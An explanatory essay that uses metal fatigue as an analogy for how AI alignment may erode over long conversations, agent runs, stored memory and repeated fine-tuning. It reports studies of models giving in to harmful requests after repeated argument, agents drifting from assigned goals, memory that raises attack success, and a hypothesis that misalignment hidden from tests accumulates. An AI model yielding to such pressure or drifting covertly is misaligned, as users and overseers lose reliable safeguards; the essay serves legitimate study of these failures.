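# Metal fatigue as an analogy for the erosion of AI alignment over long interactions

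## How metals fail under repeated loads

Metal fatigue is progressive damage to a metal from repeated loads, each too small to break it at once. It causes many breaks in axles, springs, aircraft wings and turbine blades. A part tends to break suddenly, after bearing the same load thousands or millions of times. The first published tests date from 1837. Engineers can now estimate how many loads a part will survive and how much longer it will last under lighter ones.

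Repeated pressure might also wear down AI models. Developers train the language models behind chatbots and software agents to refuse harmful requests and to stick to the goals that people give them, which is roughly what "alignment" means here. A model might refuse a request the first time but grant it after fifty rounds of argument, or lose track of a goal during a long piece of work. If models wear down the way metals do, then tests that try each prompt only once overstate how robust the models are. But "wearing down" can mean several different things, and engineers who study fatigue have exact terms for them.

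### Static strength and Wöhler's axles

A part's static strength is the single load at which it fails. Laboratories measure it by pulling a specimen harder and harder until it snaps, and repeated tests usually agree to within a few percent. Static strength is a poor guide for a part that must repeatedly carry a smaller load. According to Roylance's *Fatigue* (2001), one application of the smaller load does no harm, so a part can pass an ordinary stress calculation and still break later.

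A metal can break under a repeated load much smaller than the steady load needed to break it. In the 1860s the British engineer William Fairbairn raised and lowered a 3-tonne mass onto a wrought-iron cylinder, which fractured after 3 million repetitions. A steady load had to reach 12 tonnes to do the same, according to *History of Fatigue Testing* by the testing laboratory WMTR. Modern alloys behave the same way. *Defect-Free Fatigue* (Anand and Parks, 2004) lists an aircraft aluminium, 7075-T6, that breaks in a single pull at a stress (force per unit of area) of 579 megapascals. A stress of about 176 megapascals, less than a third of that, will also break it if the load reverses back and forth 5 million times.

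Railways made the problem urgent. In 1842 a locomotive axle broke at Versailles and about 60 people died. Axles kept breaking in large numbers. People thought vibration was turning the iron crystalline, or even blamed the earth's magnetism. August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, started by measuring how much the axles bent in use. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) describes his device, a stylus that scratched the bending of the axle onto a zinc plate over 22,000 km of ordinary journeys. The largest bending forces were 1.33 times the force from the standing load. Wöhler estimated that bends this large happened less than once a mile, so an axle meant to last 200,000 miles would be safe if it could withstand 200,000 of them.

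Railway axles were a good place to study fatigue because they go through a great many loading cycles on every journey. A loaded axle sags very slightly between its wheels, which compresses the metal along the top and stretches the metal along the bottom. After half a turn, the metal that was on top is at the bottom, so each full rotation puts every patch of the surface through one complete cycle of tension and compression.

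Starting in 1860, Wöhler published the results of fatigue tests run on purpose-built machines, and in 1870 he drew the conclusions that engineers still call Wöhler's laws. A material can break under many repeated stresses that are each below its static strength. The stress amplitude, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, matters most. A high maximum stress also lowers the amplitude that the material can bear. Wöhler therefore asked designers to use two safety factors, one for static strength and one for fatigue.

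### From slip to fracture

A metal is a mass of small crystals, or grains, oriented at different angles. Under a modest load, the part as a whole is elastic, so it stretches and springs back. But in a few unfavourably oriented grains, planes of atoms slide over one another, a process called slip. In *On the origins of fatigue strength in crystalline metallic materials*, Stinville, Charpagne and colleagues (2022) tracked slip at nanometre resolution in a large set of metals. They traced fatigue failure to these localized, irreversible events, which were visible from the earliest stages of repeated loading.

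Slip usually begins at the surface, where a grain has neighbours on only one side and less to hold it in place. When the load reverses, the planes slide back, but never quite to where they were. Schijve (2003), in *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century*, gives two reasons. The sliding hardens the metal, so some of the displaced atoms don't move back, and it exposes fresh metal to the air, which oxidises before it can return. Each movement changes almost nothing, but thousands of them build up tiny ridges and grooves on the surface, and a groove eventually deepens into a crack. Two British researchers, Ewing and Humfrey, saw this under a microscope in 1903, which disproved the theory that fatigued iron had crystallised.

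Once a crack exists, each load cycle lengthens it a little. The evidence is unusually direct. Around 1960, electron microscopes showed fine parallel lines on the faces of fatigue cracks, and tests that mixed large loads with small ones proved that each line corresponded to a single cycle. The usual formula for the growth per cycle is the Paris law,

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

where a is the length of the crack, N the number of cycles, and C and m constants of the material. ΔK measures how strongly the load concentrates at the tip of the crack. It rises in proportion to the stress and to the square root of the crack's length, so a longer crack grows faster under the same load. For metals m is often near 4, and then a crack twice as long grows four times as fast.

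This is why the part seems to break without warning. Suppose m is 4 and a crack has to grow from 0.1 mm to 2.5 mm before the part breaks, sizes that Roylance uses in an exercise. By the formula, the crack is still only 0.19 mm long after half of the load cycles this growth takes. It reaches about 0.74 mm after nine tenths of the cycles and grows the rest of the way in the last tenth. At the critical size, it tears through what is left of the part at once. The broken face has a smooth area with rings like a clamshell, where the crack grew slowly, and a rough area where it tore through.

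Anand and Parks write a part's total fatigue life as N_f = N_i + N_p, where N_i is the number of cycles needed to start a crack and N_p is the number needed to grow it to fracture. The split depends on what counts as a crack. If a crack must be visible to the naked eye, or about 1 mm long, starting one usually takes up nearly all the life of a small, smooth part. An inspector without special equipment would therefore find nothing wrong for most of that life.

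### The S-N curve and Basquin's law

An S-N curve is a plot of load level against the number of cycles a material survives at that level. To make one, a laboratory cycles a specimen at a fixed stress amplitude until it breaks, notes the count, and repeats the test at other amplitudes. The curve slopes downward: the lighter the load, the longer the life. In 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin, working largely from Wöhler's results of fifty years before, noticed that much of it becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In its modern form Basquin's law is

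stress amplitude = A(2N)^b

where N is the number of cycles to failure and 2N the number of reversals, since a cycle contains two. A is a constant of the material, and b is a small negative number that gives the slope of the line.

Because b is so small, life depends very steeply on load. At a typical value of b = -0.1, life is proportional to the stress to the power of -10, so lowering the stress by 10% multiplies life by about 2.9, and raising it by 10% leaves only 39% of the life. Course slides from TU Delft give the usual magnitude of b as 0.07 to 0.13, so the same 10% reduction multiplies life by 2.2 to 4.5, depending on the metal. Engineers therefore tend to apply their safety factor to the stress rather than to the predicted life. Anand and Parks mention a factor of about 2, and halving the stress at b = -0.1 lengthens life roughly a thousandfold.

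The steep relationship between load and life applies to high-cycle fatigue, in which metal lasts more than about 10,000 cycles. Heavier loads deform the metal permanently in every cycle and break it sooner. Under these loads, life follows a different power law and varies with the size of the permanent deformation to the power of about minus 1.67, so reducing the deformation by 10% extends life by only about 19%.

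Fatigue data scatter widely around Basquin's line. Specimens cut from the same bar and tested at the same stress can differ in life by a factor of ten or more, while static strength varies by only a few percent. Roylance points out that a static test measures the stress at failure for a fixed number of cycles (one), whereas a fatigue test measures how many cycles a specimen survives at a fixed stress. Because the curve is nearly flat, a small difference in strength becomes a much larger difference in life. With b = -0.1, a specimen 5% weaker than its neighbour lasts only 60% as long.

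Hidden flaws add to the spread in fatigue life. *Gigacycle fatigue in high strength steels* (Furuya, Hirukawa and Takeuchi, 2019) reports that 7 mm thick bars of a spring steel had distinctly lower fatigue strength than 3 mm thick bars, because a larger volume of steel is more likely to contain a large speck of foreign material. Engineers therefore describe fatigue life with a probability distribution, often the Weibull distribution, a standard family of curves for times to failure, and a single lifetime quoted for a part is at best the middle of a range.

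### The endurance limit

The S-N curve of an ordinary steel levels off after about a million cycles. The stress at which it levels off is the endurance limit, below which some materials appear to survive any number of cycles. For wrought steels, this limit is near half the static tensile strength, up to a ceiling of about 700 megapascals. The curve for aluminium keeps falling. Engineers still quote a limit for it, but they mean the stress it can survive for a large fixed number of cycles, such as 5 million, and the designer has to retire the part before its life runs out.

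*Intrinsic Fatigue Limit and the Minimum Fatigue Crack Growth Threshold* (Chapetti, Gubeljak and Kozak, 2023) presents evidence that a load at the fatigue limit can start small cracks in a metal part, which survives because the cracks stop growing. Engineers once defined the limit as the stress too low to start a crack. The paper describes polished specimens of three steels cycled 10 million times at or just below the limit. None broke, but their surfaces contained small cracks, each of which had stopped at the first strong barrier in its path, such as the boundary between two grains. In a set of low-carbon steels, the arrested cracks were as deep as one average grain, 0.055 mm.

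Researchers disagree about whether the fatigue limit holds at very high cycle counts. The book *Fatigue Limit in Metals* explains that the usual standard treats any life beyond 10 million cycles as infinite. A high-speed train goes through about a billion cycles in its lifetime, and an aircraft turbine about ten billion. At such counts, metal can fail at stresses below the supposed limit. Furuya and colleagues find that steels with a tensile strength above about 1,200 megapascals keep failing past 10 million cycles, from cracks that start at foreign particles deep inside the metal. *Mean-stress sensitivity of an ultrahigh-strength steel* reports one failure after 25.6 billion cycles and no sign of a limit. Bathias (1999) had already taken the sceptical view in a paper titled *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials*.

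An endurance limit, the stress below which a metal appears not to fail from fatigue, applies to one material under one kind of loading, up to the number of cycles tested. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *The Fatigue Behaviors of a Medium-Carbon Pearlitic Wheel-Steel with Elongated Sulfides*, tested a railway wheel steel to a billion cycles and got curves that levelled off clearly. The level was 400 to 410 megapascals when they bent a rotating bar, but 260 to 270 when they pushed and pulled one along its length at ultrasonic frequency. Saying that a part will last forever below such a limit probably goes further than the data, because no finite test can show that.

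### Adding up damage

Parts in service rarely meet one fixed load. Miner's rule is the standard way to deal with a mixture. It treats damage as adding up linearly, each cycle using a fixed fraction of life whatever the order. If a part would last N_i cycles at load level i and undergoes n_i of them, it has used n_i/N_i of its life there, and it should fail when the fractions sum to one:

Σ n_i/N_i = 1

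Suppose a part would last 100,000 cycles under a heavy load and 500,000 under a lighter one. If it goes through 20,000 cycles under the heavy load and then 300,000 under the lighter one, it uses 0.2 of its life and then another 0.6. A fifth of its life should be left, enough for 100,000 more cycles under the lighter load or 20,000 under the heavy one.

The Swedish engineer Arvid Palmgren proposed the rule in 1924, and B. F. Langer arrived at it again in 1937. It is named after Miner, who reasoned in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue* (1945) that the specimen absorbs a share of some fixed total of work in each cycle, and tested the idea on an aluminium alloy. Miner also placed several restrictions on the rule. According to Schütz, these would have made it useless in practice, but later users, including Miner, ignored them.

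The main weakness is order. In tests with two load levels, specimens that take the heavy load first usually fail before the sum reaches one, while specimens that take the light load first usually last beyond it. Manson and Halford (1985), in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, trace this to the two phases of a fatigue life: starting a crack and growing it take up different shares of the life at different load levels, so a given fraction of life at one level does not stand for the same physical state at another. They fitted a formula to a large body of such tests. After a fraction f of life at a level with life N_1, the fraction left at a level with life N_2 is

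1 - f^((N_1/N_2)^0.4)

Applied to the example above, the formula changes the verdict. After 20,000 heavy cycles the part has about 285,000 light ones left in it, so it breaks before completing the 300,000 that Miner's rule would have allowed with room to spare. Reverse the order and it outlasts the rule: after 300,000 light cycles it can still take about 62,000 heavy ones, where Miner's rule gives 40,000. (The formula exaggerates the harm of a very short first block, and Manson and Halford add a correction for that, but it would not rescue the part in this example.)

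Under Miner's rule, loads below the endurance limit add no damage, because the part's life at those loads is infinite. This is reasonable for an undamaged part. But Schütz reports that German tests in the 1930s, and hundreds of similar tests in the 1960s, showed that cycles above the limit lower the rest of the curve. A part damaged by such cycles may then break under a load it could have carried indefinitely when new.

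Some departures from the rule are for the better. One heavy overload can slow an existing crack for a long time afterwards. The overload stretches the metal just ahead of the crack, and when the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes that stretched zone, which holds the crack partly shut during later cycles. A statistical check found no strengthening effect from a period of gentle loading, although engineers in the 1930s had believed in one and even advised drivers to break in a new crankshaft with care. The specimens chosen for gentle treatment had happened to be the stronger ones. A fatigued part also does not recover if it is left to rest.

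### Parts that start with a crack

The discussion so far has assumed a part that starts without defects, but for an aircraft, a ship or a pressure vessel, engineers usually assume that a crack is present from the first day. Welding and casting leave defects, and no inspection catches the smallest of them. Engineers therefore design for a crack in the worst possible place, as large as the inspection method could miss. N_i in the sum above is then zero, and the part's whole life consists of crack growth.

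A sound laboratory specimen may spend most of its life starting a crack. A part that already has a crack skips that stage, so its life can be far shorter than the S-N curve of the sound material suggests. Metal parts built up layer by layer in a 3D printer often contain flaws larger than a grain, as Chapetti and colleagues note, and their fatigue life depends mostly on how those flaws grow. Engineers who assume a part is cracked need to know how long a crack takes to grow from the largest size an inspection could miss to the size that breaks the part, so that they can schedule inspections often enough to catch it in between.

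### The AI terms

Damage from repeated loads accumulates in an axle's metal. For something similar to happen in an AI model, the model would need somewhere to store the effects of earlier use. A language model computes its output from its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set during training. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so they are the same at the end of a conversation as at the start, whether it lasts five minutes or a week.

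The context does change. This is the text a model reads before producing its next output, including the conversation so far. In a chat, one turn is a user's message and the model's reply, and both join the context for the next turn. An agent run works similarly, with less human involvement. The model receives a task, takes a step such as running a program or opening a file, reads the result, and chooses the next step, sometimes hundreds of times. Instructions, results and the model's earlier decisions accumulate in the context, though the software may shorten or summarise the older parts when they grow too long.

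The context can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A model shown a dozen customer complaints, each with a one-word label, will label the thirteenth in the same style. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its context, with no change to its weights. The effect depends on the examples staying in the context. A new conversation uses the same weights but starts without the examples, unless the software has saved notes from the old conversation and adds them to the new one.

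## What load, damage and failure would mean for an AI model

An engineer can say what load an axle bore, how many times, and when it broke. To find out whether AI models fatigue, researchers need something they can measure in place of each of these. The closest counterparts are:

| Metal fatigue | AI model |
|---|---|
| Load | Pressure: anything in the input that pushes a model away from its intended behaviour, such as a request, an argument, an example or a competing goal |
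| Load level | How hard one such push is |
| Cycle | Exposure: one conversational turn, one example in the context or one step of an agent run |
| Static strength | Single-turn rating: a robustness score from tests that put each prompt to a fresh copy of the model once |
| Damage | Whatever earlier exposures leave behind that makes failure more likely |
| Failure | The first violation, or a lasting change in behaviour |

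Load level is the weakest part of the analogy. An engineer can state the stress in an axle in megapascals without breaking it, but pressure on a model has no unit. A researcher could give a prompt to many fresh copies of a model and count how often it produces misaligned behavior. The result would depend on the model as well as the prompt, so a prompt that works 30% of the time on one model may never work on another. The counts could still rank prompts for a single model. Log-odds suit such counts. They are the logarithm of the probability that a prompt works divided by the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, which makes small effects on a robust model easier to see.

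Static strength is a load, while a single-turn rating is usually the share of a fixed list of prompts that the model handles properly. The true equivalent of static strength would be the hardest single prompt the model withstands, but nobody can rank all possible prompts by hardness.

A broken axle stays broken, but a model that grants a harmful request on turn 12 may refuse the same request on turn 13, so researchers have to choose what counts as failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used two scores for long tasks. One counts the whole run as a failure after a single mistake, and the other checks each turn separately, regardless of earlier mistakes. A model that does badly on the first score can still do quite well on the second.

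A model draws its output at random from a set of probabilities, so it may refuse a request nineteen times and grant it on the twentieth although nothing about it has changed. It is easy to mistake this for damage. Damage requires earlier exposures to have raised the hazard, which is the chance of a first failure at this exposure, given no failure so far. From here on, "weakening" means such a rise.

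### Four kinds of load

People who say a model "wore down" in a long conversation may have any of four loads in mind, and most real conversations mix them.

A context can fill up with harmless, irrelevant text without anyone pushing the model towards anything. The equivalent in metal is an axle turning with no weight on it, which does no damage. A context can also contain many examples, such as dozens of exchanges in which an assistant grants harmful requests. A single prompt can hold all of them, so the model can be exposed many times even though the user has written only once.

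With repeated requests, the user asks for the same thing over and over, perhaps with new arguments. The context also fills up with the model's refusals, and if models copy the patterns in their context, those refusals might make the next one more likely. The fourth load is accumulated goal conflict, in which an agent has one goal and its surroundings keep favouring another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents a simulated investment fund to run for profit, while incoming emails expressed concern about the fund's effect on the environment. The conflict builds up through many small decisions, and the agent's trades become part of the record it reads.

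Sinha and colleagues showed how to separate length from content. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

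To find out why, the researchers filled the history with invented answers, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone had an effect. Adding wrong answers lowered accuracy further. Length barely affected models with more than 200 billion weights, but they still got worse as the errors increased. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

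These results are about arithmetic, and a model that copies its own bad sums may still refuse the requests it should, but the method also applies to safety tests. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds a useful control, an irrelevant block of text at least as long as the text under test. It finds that inserted blocks hurt the model's ability to carry a counter from step to step far more than its work within each step. In a safety test, the same control would be a friendly conversation as long as the hostile one. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether a model weakened because of fifty rounds of argument or just because the conversation was long.

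### Where the effect sits

Whatever the load, its effect has to be stored somewhere between one exposure and the next. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so within a conversation the effect can only be stored in the context. Anyone with access to the context can copy or delete it, whereas an engineer who finds a crack in an axle can't copy it into another axle or simply delete it. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the history, past mistakes had less effect on the models.

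An agent can also leave effects in the world it works on. In one test by Menon and colleagues, newer models took over a fund from a weaker agent that had strayed from its goal. Most recognised the right goal and put each quarter's new money into the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong shares the fund already held. The researchers count this as drift, but some of the trouble was in the portfolio, which an agent with an empty context would also have inherited.

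Many agents save notes to memory at the end of one session and read them in the next, so an interaction can shape behaviour long after its transcript has gone. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that such notes can become "silently authoritative", meaning that the agent treats a passing remark as established knowledge. Their essay reports no measurements, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) does. A coding agent built on a large Qwen3 model distilled strategies from its experience and then had them in its context for new tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With a different memory design, models sometimes behaved unsafely, but none did without the memory.

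Drift stored in an agent's memory is closer to fatigue than anything in a single conversation, because the effect builds up over separate pieces of work. But the memory is still text that someone can delete. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested models on the same questions with and without a memory built to resemble the result of earlier drift. Attacks succeeded much less often without the memory. Deleting an agent's memory also removes everything useful it had noted down.

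The effect of a user's pressure is harder to undo once it is in a summary. When a long run outgrows the context, the software may replace the older part with a summary. Suppose a user argues an agent out of a rule at step 40, and the summary at step 200 includes only the conclusion that the rule doesn't apply. A reader of the summary can't tell that the user argued for it, and nobody can restore the original text to check unless the software kept a full log. A summary might also leave out both the arguments and the conclusion, which would repair the effect by accident.

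### When the weights change

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Companies may fine-tune the same model several times as their needs change. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how this affects safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model with safety training, on medicine, then law, then computer code, with 5,000 ordinary examples for each. A longer version added finance and science. Their safety score, out of 100, averages the model's refusal of harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from bias. SafeAnchor is their method for protecting that score.

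| Safety score after | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With plain fine-tuning, the model lost 13.1 points in the first round, 16.8 in the second and 17.9 in the third. A lengthening crack would also do more damage each round. The losses then shrank to 10.9 and 7.8 in the fourth and fifth rounds, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the model having few refusals left to lose.

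They also tried all six orders of medicine, law and code. The final scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9, and repeated runs of a single order had a standard deviation of about two points. So order hardly mattered, which fits Miner's rule better than many metals do. But order matters in metal when heavy loads mix with light ones, and these three rounds all had the same number of examples. A sequence of one harsh dataset and one mild one would be a better test.

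SafeAnchor finds the directions of change in the weights that matter most for safety and limits training along them. About eight directions in each layer account for 90% of the signal it measures. After each round, it also checks how often the model refuses harmful prompts and adds brief safety training if the rate has dropped by more than 5%. This extra training was triggered after 3 of 15 rounds and recovered 2.7 points on average. These were small losses in a protected model, so it is unclear whether the same repair would restore a model that had fallen to 43.6. Unlike a railway with a fatigued axle, a developer who kept a copy of the original weights can go back to it, but the model then loses its new skills.

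Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal make a broader claim in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers use fixed, imperfect tests to select for alignment along the way. These modifications include training and the growth of an agent's long-term memory.

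The argument is based on an analogy with thermodynamics. An aligned system is in a very specific state, like a warm pot in a cold room, and random changes tend to move it into a less specific one. Testing helps correct this drift, but only where it detects misalignment, so hidden misalignment should build up over time.

Clymer and colleagues raise a good objection to this themselves. Misalignment that passes every test is also a very specific state, so it isn't clear why systems should drift towards it rather than away from it. They think the hypothesis holds only if three further claims are true. First, there must be far more ways for a model to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned. Second, training must be able to get from one to the other without passing through versions that perform worse. Third, long training must tend to end up wherever there are more possible versions. As far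 as they know, nobody has tested these claims.

One simulation modeled a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of drifting per step, and replaced any agent whose misalignment was detectable. Alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further loss of the same size took about twice as long as the one before. The decline slowed because the fastest-drifting agents were replaced, not because any agent became more resistant to drift. A similar selection effect made gently loaded metal seem to gain strength. Much more misalignment went undetected when the simulation started with a different spread of drift rates.

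Their one experiment on real models was inconclusive. They fine-tuned two models on neutral instructions and then offered them chances to break the law to protect themselves. Llama-3-70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini got worse and then better again. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either false or harmless in practice.

The SafeAnchor results support part of the hypothesis, since plain fine-tuning with no selection for safety did erode safety. But any routine test would have caught that erosion, and the results provide little evidence about hidden drift. SafeAnchor's check after each round and its final score both use prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so a change that HarmBench misses could easily go undetected in both.

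### Worn down or revealed?

When fine-tuning changes the weights, it seems fair to speak of damage. For a single conversation there is a philosophical objection. Let context A be a bare request, which the model refuses, and context B the same request after fifty rounds of argument, which it grants. The objection runs:

1. What a thing is disposed to do depends on its own make-up, so exact duplicates have the same dispositions.
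2. A model's make-up is its weights, and a conversation doesn't change them.
3. So after the conversation the model has the dispositions it had before: to refuse in A and to comply in B.
4. To wear a disposition down is to change it.
5. So nothing wore down, and B revealed a disposition that was there all along.

The first premise comes from a debate about what dispositions are. C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) gave a famous counterexample to the view that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and that a wire is live if it would conduct electricity when a conductor touched it. In the example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) retells, a dead wire is connected to a device called an electro-fink, which senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live at once. The wire would conduct if touched, but only because the test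 itself makes it live.

David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), also considers the reverse, a disposition that vanishes as soon as anyone tests it. A sorcerer will cast a spell to save a fragile glass the moment anyone strikes it. Lewis says the glass is still fragile because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, and the protection comes from the sorcerer, not the glass. His repaired definition is therefore based on the thing's own properties. It must have some property that, if it lasted long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response.

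Fifty rounds of argument change nothing in a model's weights, which had all along the property that joins with context B to cause compliance. So if we look only at the weights, the argument is not an electro-fink, because Martin's device changes the wire. Someone who thinks that models wear down might want to treat it as one, since that would mean the fresh model had no disposition to comply until the pressure gave it one.

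Not everyone accepts the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Choi and Gundersen hold that a glass inside packing material is not disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without the packing. If surroundings count in this way, a model deep in a hostile conversation has different dispositions from the same model with an empty context.

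The second premise is weaker still, because the system that answers a user is the weights plus the context, and it changes with every turn. Lewis allows that a combined system can have a disposition of its own. A person and a yellow disc, for example, can together be disposed to produce a sensation of yellow when they meet. When a system whose context contains fifty rounds of argument and one whose context contains none receive the same bare request, one refuses and the other complies. The two systems are not duplicates, so the first premise doesn't imply that they have the same dispositions.

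The outcome in B was possible from the start, but that does little to show that the interaction did no damage. Enough loads would break a new axle too, and those loads still damage it.

Some mathematics supports the idea that context acts like a change of state. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the building blocks of transformers, the design behind most language models. They proved that a block gives the same output with a context as it would give without one if its weights were slightly different:

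T_W(C, x) = T_(W+ΔW)(x), where ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here x is the word the model is working on, C is the context and W is a matrix of weights. A(x) is the input to W without the context, and δA is what the context adds to that input. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W δA, which is exactly what the context adds to the output of W.

The computer never carries out this change of weights. The change is different for every word, so there is no single set of worn weights, and it disappears when the context does. A friendly conversation also produces such a change. The result makes it reasonable to say that the system's state has changed, but the change would count as damage only if it raised the hazard.

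Handfield argues in *Unfinkable dispositions* that nothing intrinsic to a thing can be a fink on its dispositions, meaning something that removes a disposition when the conditions for showing it arise. Lewis disagrees. With the context counted as part of the system, Handfield's view implies that the system never had a disposition to refuse through fifty rounds of argument, because its own growing context would always have removed it. The system could still have had a disposition to refuse a bare request, and have lost that one.

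### The transcript test

If a model gives in to a request after fifty rounds, a tester can paste the whole transcript into a fresh copy with the same weights and repeat the last request. If the first copy had worn out like an axle, the fresh one should refuse, because an old axle's service record doesn't weaken a new axle. The fresh copy should comply as often as the first would have if the effect comes from the context.

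The second outcome follows because the same weights and the same text give the same probabilities. The transcript has to be complete, including the developer's instructions, any tool results and whatever hidden reasoning the software kept. Since outputs are partly random, a researcher should compare rates over many runs.

The test rules out wear in the weights, but it can't settle the philosophical argument, because both sides predict the same result. The objector says that duplicates of the weights have the same dispositions. The other side says that the paste has duplicated the whole system, including its changed state. Each side has a point for someone testing models. A developer could have found the failure before release by putting a fresh copy in context B, but a score from context A doesn't describe the system that a user faces on turn 51.

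Menon and colleagues found that every model they tested except GPT-4o-mini kept the investment fund on its profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. They then gave the other models the transcript of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All of them had the same transcript, so the difference came from the models. The task also mattered, since only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift after a similar handover in a simulated emergency room.

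A transcript can have this effect without containing any failure. In another test, each model ran the fund for profit for 15 steps, during which every trade that followed that goal was correct. The researchers then edited the model's original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that answers without reasoning first.

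## Repeated chances or growing weakness?

Suppose a user keeps asking a model for something harmful, and the model has a 1% chance of complying each time. Over 100 turns, the chance of at least one failure is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%, compared with 1% in a single-turn test. The risk adds up over repeated attempts even though the model has not weakened, since the hundredth request is no more likely to work than the first.

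In a fatigued axle, earlier loads make later ones more dangerous. The number of conversations that eventually fail can't show whether models weaken in the same way, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail even if it isn't weakening.

### Hazard and survival

Let T be the turn on which a conversation first fails. The hazard at turn t, the chance of a first failure there given none before, is

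h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

Survival is the chance of getting through turn t with no failure at all. It is the product of the chances of getting through each turn:

S(t) = (1 - h(1)) × (1 - h(2)) × ... × (1 - h(t))

To estimate the hazard at turn 5, researchers divide the number of conversations that first failed there by the number that reached turn 5 without failing. A conversation that ends at turn 8 without failing counts only in the estimates for the first eight turns. Putting these estimates into the product gives a Kaplan-Meier curve, which medical researchers use to track how long patients live. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots such curves for conversations of up to ten turns, and survival often fell below one half for models without its extra safety training. A constant hazard of 10% leaves only 35% of conversations intact after ten turns, so a fall that steep can occur without any weakening.

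If the hazard is constant, a conversation that has survived many turns is no more likely to fail on the next turn than a new one. At a hazard of 1% per turn, half of all conversations fail within 69 turns, and half of the survivors fail within the next 69. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern, so an atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one.

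The total risk of an unsafe reply grows with the length of the conversation, even if the turns affect one another. *TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves that if the hazard is at least p on every turn, the chance of an unsafe reply in T turns is at least 1 - (1 - p)^T. The total can't exceed the sum of the risks on each turn. For ten turns at 1% each, the total risk is therefore between 9.6% and 10%.

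To describe a hazard that changes over time, engineers often use the Weibull distribution, the same family of curves they fit to fatigue lives. Its hazard is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k-1)

where λ sets the timescale and k, the shape, says whether risk rises or falls. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, which engineers call wear-out. At k = 2, for instance, it doubles whenever t doubles. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, and at k = 0.5 it is ten times lower at turn 100 than at turn 1.

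The philosopher Toby Ord once proposed that AI agents face a constant hazard during long tasks. One reason, according to Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. Ord revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that k is probably below 1. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, puts Hamilton's estimates of k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models.

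The difference matters most for very long tasks. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts that it will complete 6% of four-hour tasks, while k = 0.7 predicts 16%. For 15-minute tasks, k = 0.7 lowers the prediction from 84% to 77%. These figures describe competence, and an agent could get steadily better at finishing a task while becoming less likely to follow the rules it was given. Still, they don't support the assumption that long runs weaken agents.

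### When the fragile conversations fail first

The average hazard can fall even if no conversation grows stronger. Suppose half of all conversations have a hazard of 20% per turn, the other half have a hazard of 0.1%, and neither hazard changes. On turn 1 the average is about 10%. By turn 10 most of the fragile conversations have already failed, so the survivors are mostly robust and the average is down to 2.5%. By turn 20 it is 0.4%.

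This sorting can also hide real weakening. If every hazard in the example grows by 5% of its value each turn, each conversation that survives to turn 10 is 55% more likely to fail on that turn than it was at the start. Yet the average hazard at turn 10 is 2.4%, slightly lower than it would be without weakening, because the fragile conversations fail even sooner.

More fragile conversations tend to drop out earlier, and this sorting can only lower the average failure rate among those that remain. A rising average therefore needs another explanation, such as weakening or stronger pressure on later turns. A falling average can occur whether or not individual conversations weaken, because sorting can outweigh the effect of weakening.

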